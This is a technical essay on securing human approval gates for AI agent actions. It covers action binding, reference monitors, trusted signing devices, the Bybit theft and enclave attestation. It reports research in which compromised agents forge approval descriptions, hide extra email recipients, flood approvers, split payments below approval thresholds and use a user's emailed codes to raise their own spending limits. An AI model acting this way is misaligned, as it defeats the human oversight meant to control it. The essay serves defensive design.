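ASU handles one approver per request. For the two-of-three rule in the archive example, the gate would have to hold the request until it has valid signatures from two different people.

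### A check that every action has to pass

Binding an approval to one exact action is useless if the action can run without reaching the check. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the basic requirements for such a check. It described a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. The monitor has to be tamper-proof, the system has to invoke it every time, and it has to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

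In an approval gate, the enforcement point is the reference monitor. Anderson argued that if a system suspends the monitor's check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to be as tamper-proof and as easy to analyse as the monitor itself. In the archive example, this applies to a script that restores the archive to outside storage after a failure, and to the console the cloud engineer uses to manage storage accounts.

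Anderson gave the example of a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each program to its own memory. The hardware suspended most of this checking while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. One could call the operating system part of the monitor, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely.

ASU is far smaller, with about 5,600 lines of Python for the gateway and 610 for the approval page, so a small team can read all of it. But the gateway also depends on a web framework, the Python interpreter and an operating system, and few companies will read those. Hiring people to attack the system is a poor substitute for reading the code because, as Anderson pointed out, their failure to break in doesn't show that the system is secure.

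Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check authority for every access to every object. The principle explicitly covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Administrators do much of their work at these times, so a gate that opens during a restart or repair gives them a way to override it.

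Kite's *Passkey security overhaul* (2026) shows how a product can bind approvals well and still leave a way around them. For wallet transfers, agent sessions and the addition or removal of passkeys, the approver's passkey signs a challenge that commits to the type of action, its target and a hash of its parameters. But each enforcement point has a configuration setting that turns the check off. Kite provides this setting so that operators can back out of a faulty release, which is reasonable, but it also lets anyone who can edit the setting remove the need for a signature.

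Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against relying on the remembered result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since. ASU's protocol, as described, relies on such a result. The gateway checks the signature when the phone returns it, and the retry in step 6 depends on the stored status. This is consistent with Kodathala and colleagues' assumption that the gateway's store is trusted, but it would not stop a database engineer who can write "approved" into that store.

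A gate meant to resist the engineer has to repeat the full check just before execution. It should recompute the hash from the stored record, verify each signature and confirm that both approvers are still on the list. This takes almost no time, since ASU took a median of 0.144 milliseconds to verify a stored receipt.

The check should also refuse an action when it encounters an error, such as a malformed signature or an approver list that fails to load. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access unless the system finds a reason to allow it, and a gate should hold unlisted actions for the same reason.

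Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a 2026 standard for policies on agents, sets rules for such failures. It defines eight points at which a policy can allow an agent's action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it, and the host applies the verdict. These points cover only the agent's actions. An administrator who opens the storage console bypasses them, so the company also has to control the credential.

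### Withholding the credential

The enforcement point should be unable to make the copy until the check succeeds, and everyone else should be unable to make it at all. In the archive example, the company first removes write access to outside storage from the agent, the dashboard and every staff account. The enforcement point then works in a fixed order:

1. Recompute the hash of the stored record and rebuild the challenge.
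2. Verify two signatures from different approvers, the expiry time and the policy version.
3. Mark the approval as consumed.
4. Obtain a credential that can write this one file to this one destination and expires within minutes.
5. Make the copy.

If the gate keeps a permanent storage credential in its memory, an administrator of the machine may be able to read it and use it elsewhere. ASU has an alternative mode in which the gateway issues a short-lived signed token instead of executing the action itself. The token contains the record's hash, the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. The service that performs the action verifies the token and refuses to accept the same number twice.

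A stolen token is of little use because it covers one action for a short time. The greater danger is misuse of the gateway's own signing key, since anyone who can use that key can issue a token for any action. Keeping the key in an HSM doesn't remove this danger because, as Sambrook and Sovio stress, the hardware cannot distinguish an intended request from an injected one.

Their own system adds several layers of checks before a request reaches the hardware. In tests with three models that followed injected instructions, these layers cut the attack success rate from 18.1% to zero (n = 144). But the tests addressed a misled agent, not a malicious operator. In this design, an operator registers the approved hash and each new registration overwrites the last, so an operator could replace the hash just before the agent signs. The researchers also assume that nobody has compromised the core of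 the operating system.

The storage service could instead verify the approvers' signatures itself. It would need the approvers' public keys and the rule that two must sign, and the gateway would only carry messages. An administrator of the gateway could then delay or lose an approval but not forge one. Few companies can change how their storage provider checks requests, so this probably means putting a small service in front of the storage, run by someone other than the gateway's administrator. That service becomes the enforcement point, so its operator belongs in the inventory.

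### One approval, and one changed field

Suppose request 2041 is to copy the September evaluation archive to the auditor's storage, at the address "auditor-intake". The gate builds the record, whose hash begins with 4f9a. The head of evaluations and the lawyer read the request, and their devices sign a challenge containing that hash, the identifier, the nonce and the policy hash. The enforcement point rebuilds the challenge from its stored data, finds the same value in both signed messages and verifies the signatures. It marks request 2041 as consumed and makes the copy.

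Suppose that after both people have signed but before the copy starts, the database engineer changes the stored destination to "auditor-intake2", an account the engineer owns. The enforcement point hashes the altered record and gets a value that begins b27c. The rebuilt challenge no longer matches the one in the signed messages, so the enforcement point refuses the copy.

The engineer might also edit the signed messages to contain the new challenge. The comparison would then succeed, but signature verification would fail because the devices signed the old messages. To pass both tests, the engineer would need two approvers' private keys or a second record with the same hash.

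Changing the status is easier. The record, the challenge and both signatures are still valid if the engineer resets request 2041 from "consumed" to "approved" after the copy. The cryptography shows what the approvers agreed to but not whether the action has already happened, so the action runs again, as it did after a rollback in the runtime audit.

An expiry time limits how long this trick works if the engineer cannot set back the clock. The receiving service offers stronger protection if it keeps its own list of used identifiers, as in ASU's token mode. The engineer would then have to alter two systems, and ideally a different person administers the second.

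The team can check all of this on the test system it used for the inventory. After a properly approved copy succeeds, the team changes one character in each field in turn, and the gate should refuse every time. The team also submits one approval twice at the same moment, restores a backup from before the execution and tries the approval again, and disconnects the approver list to check that the gate still refuses. Finally, it tries to write to the destination from every other account in the company, and all of these attempts should fail.

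### What the formal analysis proves

Kodathala and colleagues analysed ASU with the Tamarin prover, which searches for attacks across any number of sessions. In their analysis, the attacker is the agent, which chooses every tool call and explanation, sees every signature and everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message.

The researchers wrote 53 lemmas, which are precise statements for the prover to confirm or refute, and the prover gave the expected result for all 53. Not all of these results are proofs of security, because some lemmas concern weaker designs or versions of ASU with an assumption removed. The researchers expected the prover to refute many of those.

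For ASU, the prover confirmed that an action runs only if the approver approved it first, and that each approval allows at most one execution. It also confirmed that a third party with only the public key can determine which record the approver's device signed. Some of these results depend on one or more of three assumptions, and the prover found an attack each time one was removed.

| Hypothesis | Attack when it is removed | What still holds |
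|---|---|---|
| H1: The approver decides from the gateway's description, not the agent's explanation | The agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice", and the approver agrees | The signature covers the real payment |
| H2: Only the device's owner can enrol a person's first passkey | The agent enrols its own passkey and approves its own calls | Each approval leads to at most one execution |
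| H3: The page shows the record that matches the challenge | The page shows one action and obtains a signature for another | The signature proves which action the device signed |

The weaker designs failed the tests they were expected to fail. A passkey approval that named only the run or session passed the single-use test but failed both binding tests. ASU without its "consumed" status failed only the single-use test.

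The model leaves out nonces and expiry times because each approval in it already has a fresh identifier that serves the same purpose. The proofs therefore don't show whether a real gate handles an expired approval correctly.

Administrators who run the gateway can break two of the three hypotheses. They can issue enrolment links, which affects H2, and alter the page that the approver reads, which affects H3. The proofs only assume H1, which is about the approver's attention.

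### Changed, replayed and stretched approvals

Kodathala and colleagues also attacked working versions of the designs. They ran 27,108 scripted trials with a compromised agent and judged success by what happened in a mock ledger rather than by the agent's report.

Four of the attacks came after the approval. The agent changed the arguments, replayed a used approval to make an $80 payment twice, used a grant for status emails to email a new recipient, or redirected a file link. Each attack had a success rate of 1.00 against a passkey approval that did not name the action and 0.00 against ASU. One-time codes did no better than the unbound passkey against changed arguments and redirected links, since a code doesn't specify what it approves.

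The researchers simulated the approvers in these trials with a program that reads the most visible fields and overlooks differences at assumed rates, such as 20% for a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign. These assumptions hardly affect the results on changed arguments and replay, because those attacks happen after the approver has finished and the gateway blocks them by comparing hashes and checking the status.

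A grant in ASU can authorize more than one action. It fixes the recipient, account and file path, and only a capped amount and some text can vary. But with a simulated approver who agreed without reading 30% of the time, the grant-stretching attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 30% in a similar design without grants. A careless approval of a grant also approves its later uses. An action as serious as the archive copy should therefore need a new signature every time.

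Binding also has no effect on actions that the policy allows without approval. The simulated agent split a $500 payment into ten payments of $50, each below the approval threshold, and succeeded every time. When the gateway also limited the total amount paid over a period, the attack failed. Someone could split the evaluation archive in the same way if the gate required approval only for large files.

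Two other systems passed the researchers' binding tests. Microsoft's toolkit refused an action that had changed since its approval, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol rejected every such attack the researchers tried. A company can therefore find working examples of binding without adopting ASU, which is a research prototype.

The gateway adds negligible delay. On a laptop, it took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey's signature. These figures exclude network delay and the approver's reading time. Reading will usually be by far the largest part of the wait.

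Like the proofs, the trials assume a trustworthy gateway host, but an administrator runs that host. Repeating the check just before execution stops a database engineer who can only edit stored requests, but not an administrator who can replace the program that does the checking.

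## What the approver's signing device must prove

An administrator who cannot forge or alter an approval may still trick an approver into giving one. Suppose the lawyer opens request 2041 on an office computer. The page describes a copy to "auditor-intake", but the administrator has altered the page so that it sends the lawyer's security key the challenge for a different request, for a copy to the administrator's own account. When the lawyer touches the key, it produces a genuine signature that matches the administrator's request. The signature passes every check at the enforcement point, although the lawyer never saw that request.

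### The Bybit theft

Thieves used this method in February 2025 against Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released it only after at least three people had signed, according to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. The signers reviewed each transaction on a web page run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software. They signed with Ledger hardware wallets, small devices with their own screens.

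The thieves first compromised the laptop of a developer at Safe. They then bypassed multi-factor authentication by hijacking the developer's sessions with Amazon's cloud service, according to a statement by Safe quoted in *Compromised Developer's Laptop at the Center of $1,400,000,000 Bybit Heist* (Rokhy, 2025). Investigators concluded that on 19 February someone replaced a JavaScript file used by Safe's web page (Richardson, 2025, *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*). Two days later, Bybit's signers opened the page to make a routine transfer.

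BlockSec (2026) describes how the page displayed a legitimate transaction while the altered code sent a different one to the Ledger devices. Once the signers approved it, the substituted transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with the thieves' own version, and the thieves emptied the wallet. In its initial findings, the security firm Sygnia reported no compromise of Bybit's own systems, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

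The Ledger screens gave the signers a chance to notice the switch. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last person to sign, later said he had not checked the transaction data on his device, according to CertiK's *Bybit incident technical analysis*. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) also blames the limits of "blind signing", in which the owner approves data that the device cannot display in readable form. If so, a more careful signer might have missed the switch too.

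Like Safe's developer, the platform administrator in the archive example holds no signing key but can change the page that the signers trust. Requiring more signers is a weak defence against this, because one altered page can mislead all of them.

### Why the approver's computer is not enough

Breckenridge and colleagues work out what a signing device needs in order to prevent such deception. Their model starts with three parties:

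- The human, H, decides whether to approve.
- The platform, P, is the computer on which the human works. The attacker controls it completely.
- The service, S, checks the approval and performs the action.

H and S can communicate only through P. In the archive example, P is the lawyer's office computer and S is the enforcement point. The attacker in the paper is an AI agent, but the proofs don't depend on that, so they also cover an administrator who controls the approver's computer or the page it displays. They don't cover an administrator who can alter S, because the model assumes S is honest.

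A protocol begins by enrolling the approver, which gives S a verification key, vk. To approve a message m, the parties exchange messages until S has a proof π, such as a signature. Verify(vk, m, π) equals 1 if the proof is valid. A protocol is "approval-binding" if, for every m and π that the attacker can produce,

Verify(vk, m, π) = 1 implies Approved(m) = 1.

Approved(m) equals 1 only if H received a request for m and agreed to it. A protocol is "complete" if S obtains a valid proof whenever H agrees and nobody interferes.

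No protocol between H, P and S alone can be both complete and approval-binding (Theorem 4 of the paper). In the proof, the attacker runs an imitation of the human on P. The imitation receives every request meant for H and agrees to it. Since S communicates only with P, it receives exactly the same messages as if a real human had agreed. A complete protocol has to accept those messages, so S accepts them here too. But the real human never saw the request, so Approved(m) = 0 and the protocol is not approval-binding.

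A password doesn't help, because the human sets it up and types it on the computer that the attacker controls. Emailed codes fail if the attacker can read the inbox. Breckenridge and colleagues found that AI models with access to their user's email will often use such a code to raise their own spending limit.

### Two conditions that a trusted device must meet

The solution is to add a trusted entity, T, that the attacker does not control. T could be a device the approver carries, secure hardware inside the computer, or a bank branch where people meet in person. T's usefulness depends on what the attacker can do to the messages it exchanges with the human and the service.

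| Channel label | Can the attacker read messages? | Can the attacker insert messages? |
|---|---|---|
| ins (insecure) | Yes | Yes |
| auth (authentic) | Yes | No |
| conf (confidential) | No | Yes |
| sec (secure) | No | No |

The attacker can also delay or drop messages on any channel, so no device can guarantee that an approval arrives.

Let ℓ(X→Y) be the label of the channel from X to Y. According to Theorem 7, a complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

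(i) ℓ(T→H) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(H→T) ∈ {auth, sec}

(ii) ℓ(S→T) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(T→S) ∈ {auth, sec}

Condition (i) requires that either the device can show the approver something the attacker cannot read, or the approver can tell the device something the attacker cannot forge. Condition (ii) requires the same of the service and the device.

The proof that both conditions are necessary again uses imitation. If condition (i) fails, the attacker can run a copy of the human, read everything the device shows, and send the copy's answers to the device. If condition (ii) fails, the attacker can imitate the device as well, and the service enrols a key the attacker made.

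The researchers prove that the conditions are sufficient by constructing protocols that work. If the channel from T to S is authentic, the device creates a key pair and sends the public key to the service. If only the channel from S to T is confidential, the service sends the device a secret signing key, which the device uses to sign its own public key. The attacker never learns the secret key, so it cannot get another public key accepted.

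There are also two ways to approve. With an authentic channel from H to T, the approver enters the message on the device, which signs it. With a confidential channel from T to H, the device displays the message beside a fresh code. If the approver agrees, they type both into the untrusted computer, and the device signs only if the message and code match its record. Either enrollment method works with either approval method.

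These proofs assume perfect cryptography, so the attacker can never guess a fresh value or forge a signature. A real device that used short codes would therefore need to limit the number of guesses.

### What the key can prove

A device meets condition (ii) through an attested key, which comes with a manufacturer's certificate that a genuine device generated it. Attestation can also show whether the private key is non-extractable, meaning that nobody can copy it out of the device. The key needs to be non-extractable unless the approver can be trusted not to share a copy. A busy lawyer, for example, might give a copy to an assistant, an AI agent or the administrator, and the service could not distinguish their signatures from the lawyer's.

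Breckenridge and colleagues call a system weak if it is secure only when the approver is honest, and strong if it stays secure when the approver tries to delegate. A strong system also improves accountability, because an approver cannot later claim that an agent had a copy of the key and approved the action alone. An approver can still approve a request without reading it. If the key is non-extractable, a person who loses the device needs a secure way to enrol a replacement.

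*Agent Authenticator* proposes a scale for how well hardware protects an agent's key, and a company could use it for approvers too. Level AL0 covers software keys, AL1 covers keys stored by the operating system without hardware isolation, and AL2 covers dedicated secure hardware. AL3 also isolates the agent's code. Requiring AL2 would exclude a key file on a laptop but allow a device with no screen, because the scale doesn't cover what the approver sees.

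### What the screen and the button can prove

Condition (i) depends on the device's display and input. A display is trusted if the attacker cannot make a false request appear to come from the device. A browser tab on an untrusted computer fails this test because the attacker can copy its appearance exactly.

An input is trusted if software cannot operate it. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes an example, a physical link between a button and the device's security chip. Apple designed the link so that even software with full control of the operating system cannot fake a press. On an iPhone with Face ID, the owner double-presses the side button to confirm a payment.

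A button press shows only that somebody agreed, so the approver also needs a trusted display to know what they are agreeing to. With a trusted keypad, the approver can instead type the message into the device. This is practical for a payee and an amount, but not for a full action record with a 256-bit file hash.

A security key without a screen is therefore not enough. Its private key is attested and non-extractable, which meets condition (ii), and software cannot press its button. But it fails condition (i) because the computer controls both what the key signs and what the approver is told about it. The key does not protect the archive if the administrator controls the approval page.

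Breckenridge and colleagues apply the two conditions to ten devices and methods.

| Device or method | Trusted display | Trusted input | Attested key | Non-extractable key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger Nano X | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger Flex or Stax | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger Nano X with a key from its recovery seed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
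| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Countersign phone app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| World app | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Push-approval app | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Neither |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | No | No | No | No | Neither |
| Code by text message or email | No | No | No | No | Neither |

The Talisman is a USB token with a screen and keypad, which banks and other companies issue to their customers. The service puts the action into the WebAuthn challenge, the token displays it, and the user enters a PIN on the token to sign. Since web services already use WebAuthn, the Talisman looks like the easiest of the dedicated devices to fit to an approval gate.

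The Ledger results describe what the hardware could support if somebody wrote an app that displays the whole message and signs it with the device's attested key. Most existing Ledger apps use keys derived from a recovery seed, a secret that the owner keeps as a backup. These keys support only the weak form because the owner could load the seed into other software. The app matters as much as the screen because, as the Bybit theft shows, a trusted display is of little use if the signer can't interpret or doesn't read what it shows.

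Push-approval apps, which show a request on a phone for the user to accept, come close. Breckenridge and colleagues examined the widely used Duo, making favourable assumptions where they couldn't see its source code. Its enrolment code appears on the user's computer, so an agent there could enrol its own key. The service also receives an "allow" message instead of a proof. A company that trusts Duo to check attestation and report honestly could get better protection on Android, but an outside auditor could not verify it.

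The World app, which proves that its user is a unique human, accepts a tap on the phone's screen, and other software may be able to simulate the tap. Six-digit codes are weaker still, because a code is valid for any action in its time window.

### Countersign, an approval app for ordinary phones

Countersign is a prototype by Breckenridge and colleagues that makes the approver's phone the trusted entity. Its core is about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each phone app. The app creates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware and sends the public key to the service, together with an attestation tied to a fresh challenge. To approve an action, the user reads the message in the app and scans a fingerprint or face. The phone then uses the key to sign the exact text on the screen.

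On Android, a certificate from Google shows that secure hardware holds the signing key, that the right app created it and that every use requires a biometric check. Google's Play Integrity service reports whether the app is the version distributed through Google's store and whether the phone runs an unmodified operating system.

Apple's equivalent, App Attest, provides less evidence. It confirms that a genuine copy of the app holds the key but cannot detect a jailbreak, which removes the restrictions on the phone's operating system. An App Attest key also cannot require a face scan, so Countersign creates a second key that does and signs its public half with the App Attest key. The service then has to rely on the app for the face-scan requirement, which an attacker who compromises the operating system might bypass.

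The evidence can also be out of date. Countersign requests a new Play Integrity report for each Android approval, but the phone measures its system only at start-up, so the report may not show an attack that happened after the last restart. On an iPhone, the service receives no information about the phone's integrity after enrolment.

On both systems, Countersign depends on the operating system to keep other apps from interfering with its screen. Android used to offer a stronger feature, Protected Confirmation, in which secure hardware displayed the message and signed what it had displayed. Android deprecated it because few apps adopted it and it was costly to maintain. Bringing it back would remove one of Countersign's main assumptions.

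An administrator might find it simpler to change the approval app itself. Attestation shows only that the phone has the app its publisher released. If the company publishes its own app and the administrator can release updates, the administrator could release a version that shows one action, signs another and still passes the check. Someone outside the administrator's control should therefore publish the app.

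### What approvers catch when the display is truthful

A trusted display must also show the approver something useful. The ASU gateway's approval page shows a description, called a card, that the gateway builds from the stored action record. Kodathala and colleagues compared these cards with cards written by the agent.

In one test, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address. The agent's approval card leaves out the blind copy, so the email looks harmless. ASU's card lists both recipients in its title and includes a warning that there are two. When the researchers showed the cards to 15 language models, all 15 approved the agent's version and refused ASU's.

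A larger test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on AI agents. It included 609 pairs, each combining a user's task with an action that an attacker wanted. For each pair, the agent described the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. These forged descriptions succeeded 54% of the time against agent-written cards (95% confidence interval 42% to 65%) and 3% of the time against ASU's cards (0% to 11%). All the successes against ASU's cards involved actions that the policy allowed without approval.

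The approver in this test was a program that compared every detail of the card with the user's task. No person is that thorough, so 3% is a best case. ASU's card also includes the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. A simulated approver that believed the explanation let through 54% of the attacks, no fewer than with an agent-written card. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%, which is a good reason to leave it out for an action as serious as the archive copy.

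Leaving out other details is risky. The researchers tested a card that, like some banking devices, showed only the payee and amount. Their simulated approver sometimes overlooked differences. Even when the agent described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks succeeded with this card, compared with 6% with the full card. For the archive, a short summary such as "copy archive to auditor" could hide a changed account or file.

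The wording on a card can also mislead the approver. In the form-based approval prompts of the Model Context Protocol, Kodathala and colleagues padded a message with 400 blank characters and sent the same request for a payment of 10 as for a payment of 10,000 to another account. ASU's card makes hidden characters visible, lists every recipient and keeps names chosen by the agent apart from its own labels. A company that builds a display for its signing device would need similar rules.

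Some deployed agents already use a model as an automated approver. The 15 models also judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. Across all models and repeated runs, they caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown ASU's card. Every model did better with the card. They did worst on attacks that replaced one plausible value with another, catching 88% of them even with the card.

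More detail also produced more false refusals. The models refused no harmless requests when they saw only the agent's description, but they refused 16% when they saw the card. Of those 103 refusals, 88 cited placeholder text that stood in for real messages. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. A company should therefore test its cards with realistic content.

None of these experiments involved human approvers. They show that a description written by the requester can hide the evidence an approver needs, but they don't show how often a tired lawyer would spot that evidence on an accurate card.

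### A second device and a flood of requests

Kodathala and colleagues also tested whether moving the card to a phone improved security. They compared ASU with a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer. The results matched in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and approver, and in every AgentDojo test. The other three combinations differed because only the phone version offered to approve similar actions later.

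This null result occurred because the agent was compromised in every trial but the computer's display was not, so the card was accurate in both places. The Bybit thieves did falsify the display on the signers' computers, and an administrator could do the same. A second device is useful against that threat if the administrator cannot change what it displays. A phone that only opens the administrator's web page would add little.

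An attacker can also send requests until an approver gives in. With no limits on requests, this attack succeeded every time against the simulated approver who sometimes overlooked details. ASU's limits reduced the success rate to between 45% and 60%. By default, a session can have at most one request pending and make up to six calls a minute, and three refusals lock the requester out. These limits reduce the number of attempts, but the approver can still make a mistake on any attempt that remains.

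The agent runtimes in the same researchers' audit did worse. None of the seven they could test for flooding limited the number of pending approvals, and in five, a single model turn created 20.

Requiring more signatures helps only if the approvers are usually careful. If each of three approvers independently accepts a false request with probability p, a two-of-three quorum lets it through with probability

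3p² − 2p³.

At p = 0.1 the result is 0.028, but at p = 0.5 it is still 0.5. The approvers are also unlikely to be independent if they all read the same page.

Asking for approval less often can also help. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers who became more careless with each request in a session. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when every action needed approval, 62% when none did, and 31% when only payments of certain amounts or to new payees did. The ranking depended on how quickly the researchers assumed approvers would tire, so it doesn't show which policy is best. In the archive example, the company could reserve the signing device for copies that leave the company and use a simpler approval for routine file work.

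### Choosing a device

A device that passes every check below still depends on an honest enforcement point.

| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The device displays the full action in readable form | Make the approval page show a false destination and confirm that the device shows the real one |
| The administrator cannot alter that display | List everyone who can update the device's firmware or app, or change the text it receives |
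| Approval requires a physical act that software cannot imitate | Try to approve through remote-control and accessibility software |
| The key is attested | Try to enrol a key made in software, which the service should reject |
| Nobody can copy the private key | Check that the attestation says so, and reject keys that come from a recovery seed |
| The enrolled device belongs to the right person | Enrol it in person and require a PIN or biometric check for every approval |
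| No weaker method can replace it | Try to approve with an emailed code, a text message or a backup passcode |
| The approver can cope with the number of requests | Submit 20 requests at once and check that the limits hold |
| Approvers notice false requests | Include harmless false requests in a drill and count how many they approve |

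## Keeping administrators from changing the software that checks approvals

Even if both approvers use well-chosen devices and read every word they display, the archive copy depends on a program that one administrator may be able to replace. The replacement could accept any signature, or run the proper check and ignore the result.

An administrator who can change the software that checks approvals can have the copy authorised without the required approvals, even if the authorising key is kept in an HSM, because the program outside the HSM decides what the key signs.

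### DigiNotar's hardware keys

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates that let browsers recognise genuine websites, and it kept its signing keys in hardware security modules (HSMs). In July 2011, an intruder who had taken over the servers that sent requests to those HSMs obtained at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept the connections of users in Iran. The intruder did not need to copy a key, because the HSMs signed what the compromised servers requested.

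Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach, found that the intruder had also tampered with logs on the compromised servers. After the false Google certificate was discovered in late August, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

An administrator of the approval gate already has the access that DigiNotar's intruder had to gain. To guard against the administrator, the system that holds the key has to check which program is trying to use the key.

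### A permit key that only the right program can use

An enclave makes this check possible. In the archive example, the company moves the enforcement point into an enclave on a machine the administrator runs. A small executing service with a different operator holds the storage credential and accepts only permits signed by the enclave. A separate key service holds the permit key until an enclave qualifies for it.

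1. The company compiles the checking software and computes a hash of the result, called its measurement. The approvers sign the measurement, which puts it on a list of permitted releases.
2. The administrator starts the software in an enclave. The processor measures the code and initial settings as it loads them. The administrator can choose which program to load but not which measurement the processor reports.
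3. The enclave creates a temporary key pair and asks the key service for the permit key. Its attestation covers the measurement, the temporary public key and a random number that the key service has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old attestation.
4. The key service checks the attestation and the list of releases. It then encrypts the permit key so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read it.
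5. For each request, the enclave verifies the action record, the approvers' signatures and the quorum.
6. If the check succeeds, the enclave signs a permit for that one action.
7. The executing service verifies the permit, records it as used and makes the copy.

Let m be the measurement, R the list of permitted releases, f the version of the processor's firmware and f_min the oldest version the company accepts. The key service releases the permit key k only if

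the attestation is valid, m ∈ R, and f ≥ f_min.

With A as the action record and H as the hash function, the permit is

P = Sign(k; H(A), request identifier, recipient, expiry).

If the administrator changes one instruction in the checking software, m changes and the key service refuses the request. The altered program can still run, but it cannot produce a permit. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a working system that distributes its keys in a similar way. Its machines pass the service's private key to a new machine only after verifying the new machine's attestation.

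The executing service needs as much protection as the enclave, because an administrator who can change which public key the service trusts can install their own and sign permits without the enclave.

### What attestation proves

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chain of keys behind it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes this chain for a widely used technology that protects whole virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical server). AMD keeps a root key in HSMs and uses it only to sign a key for each family of processors. The family key signs a certificate for a key unique to each chip and firmware version. The chip derives this key from secrets fused into its silicon and signs the attestation with it.

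If the chain is intact, a valid attestation proves that a genuine chip with a stated firmware version loaded code with a stated measurement. It does not prove that the code is correct. An enclave whose program accepts a quorum of zero will still produce a valid attestation. Howard and colleagues explicitly assume that both their framework and the application running on it are correctly written.

Measurement also happens at launch, so it may miss whatever the program loads afterwards. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) mentions an attack, published by the security firm, that swaps a machine-learning model's weights as software loads the model. A similar attack on an approval gate would swap in a settings file with a different approver list. The enclave therefore has to verify signatures on its settings as well as on approvals, and refuse to load plug-ins that the measurement does not cover.

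An attestation also doesn't necessarily show which machine is answering. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. Each AMD chip has its own key, so a key service could reduce the risk by dealing only with machines on a list, but somebody would have to control that list too.

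Finally, everyone has to trust the manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that nothing in the protocol stops a manufacturer from colluding with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a fake enclave. This danger is remote if the gate is meant to restrain a company's own administrator, but it matters more if the gate is meant to restrain a government.

### What the administrator can still do

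The administrator of the host machine cannot alter the measured program without losing the permit key, but still controls almost everything around it.

| What the administrator controls | Possible misuse | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Install a release that skips the check, or an old one with a known fault | Require the quorum to sign each release, and withdraw faulty ones |
| Key provisioning | Add their own program to the key service's list | Require the quorum to sign every change to the list |
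| Stored state | Restore yesterday's disk to revive a used approval | Use a monotonic counter or copies on independent machines |
| Inputs | Supply false settings or hide an approver's removal | Accept only signed inputs, and give them expiry dates |
| The clock | Set the time back to revive an expired approval | Get signed time from outside, and check expiry again at the executing service |
| The power switch | Stop all approvals | Keep a second site under another operator |

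The company cannot prohibit all changes to the software, because someone has to be able to fix faults. It can require the quorum to sign each release, so that updates need signed approval like other gated actions. An urgent patch then has to wait for at least two people to sign it.

The signatures provide little assurance if the approvers are signing a measurement that came from a developer's build server. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, so a reviewer outside the development team can read the source, compile it and check that the measurement matches. Making a build reproducible takes work because compilers often insert dates, file paths and other details that differ between machines.

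Publishing each measurement lets outsiders see how many versions the company has permitted and ask about any they do not recognise. The company also has to remove old releases from the list of permitted versions, because a two-year-old version with a serious bug still carries genuine signatures, and an administrator could install it to exploit the bug.

An administrator who can edit the key service's rules can defeat the whole design, and this is often possible when the key service and the enclave run in the same cloud account. One way to reduce the risk is to have each enclave create its own permit key instead of using a key service. The executing service checks the enclave's attestation and then registers the public half of the key. The private key never leaves the enclave, but every restart requires a new registration, and anyone who can register keys by hand can override the approval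 check.

Encrypting the enclave's disk hides its contents but does not show whether they are current. If the administrator shuts down the enclave and restores yesterday's copy of the disk, request 2041 is no longer marked as consumed, and an approver the company removed this morning is back on the list.

A monotonic counter is a number that hardware can increase but never decrease. Each time the enclave saves its state, it increases the counter and stores the new value s with the state. When it restarts, it accepts the state only if

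s = c,

where c is the counter's current value. Yesterday's copy has a lower number and fails. However, a crash between increasing the counter and saving the state leaves no copy with the right number, so the company needs a recovery procedure, which itself needs a quorum.

Hardware support is also uncertain. Howard and colleagues note that the monotonic counters for Intel SGX, an older enclave technology, have been deprecated. Their framework avoids counters by running on several machines. A crashed machine can never resume from its own disk and must rejoin with a new identity and learn the current state from the others. With n machines, the service survives ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ failures, so three machines tolerate one failure and five tolerate two. The extra machines do not by themselves prevent a rollback if one administrator can restart all of them from old disks at once.

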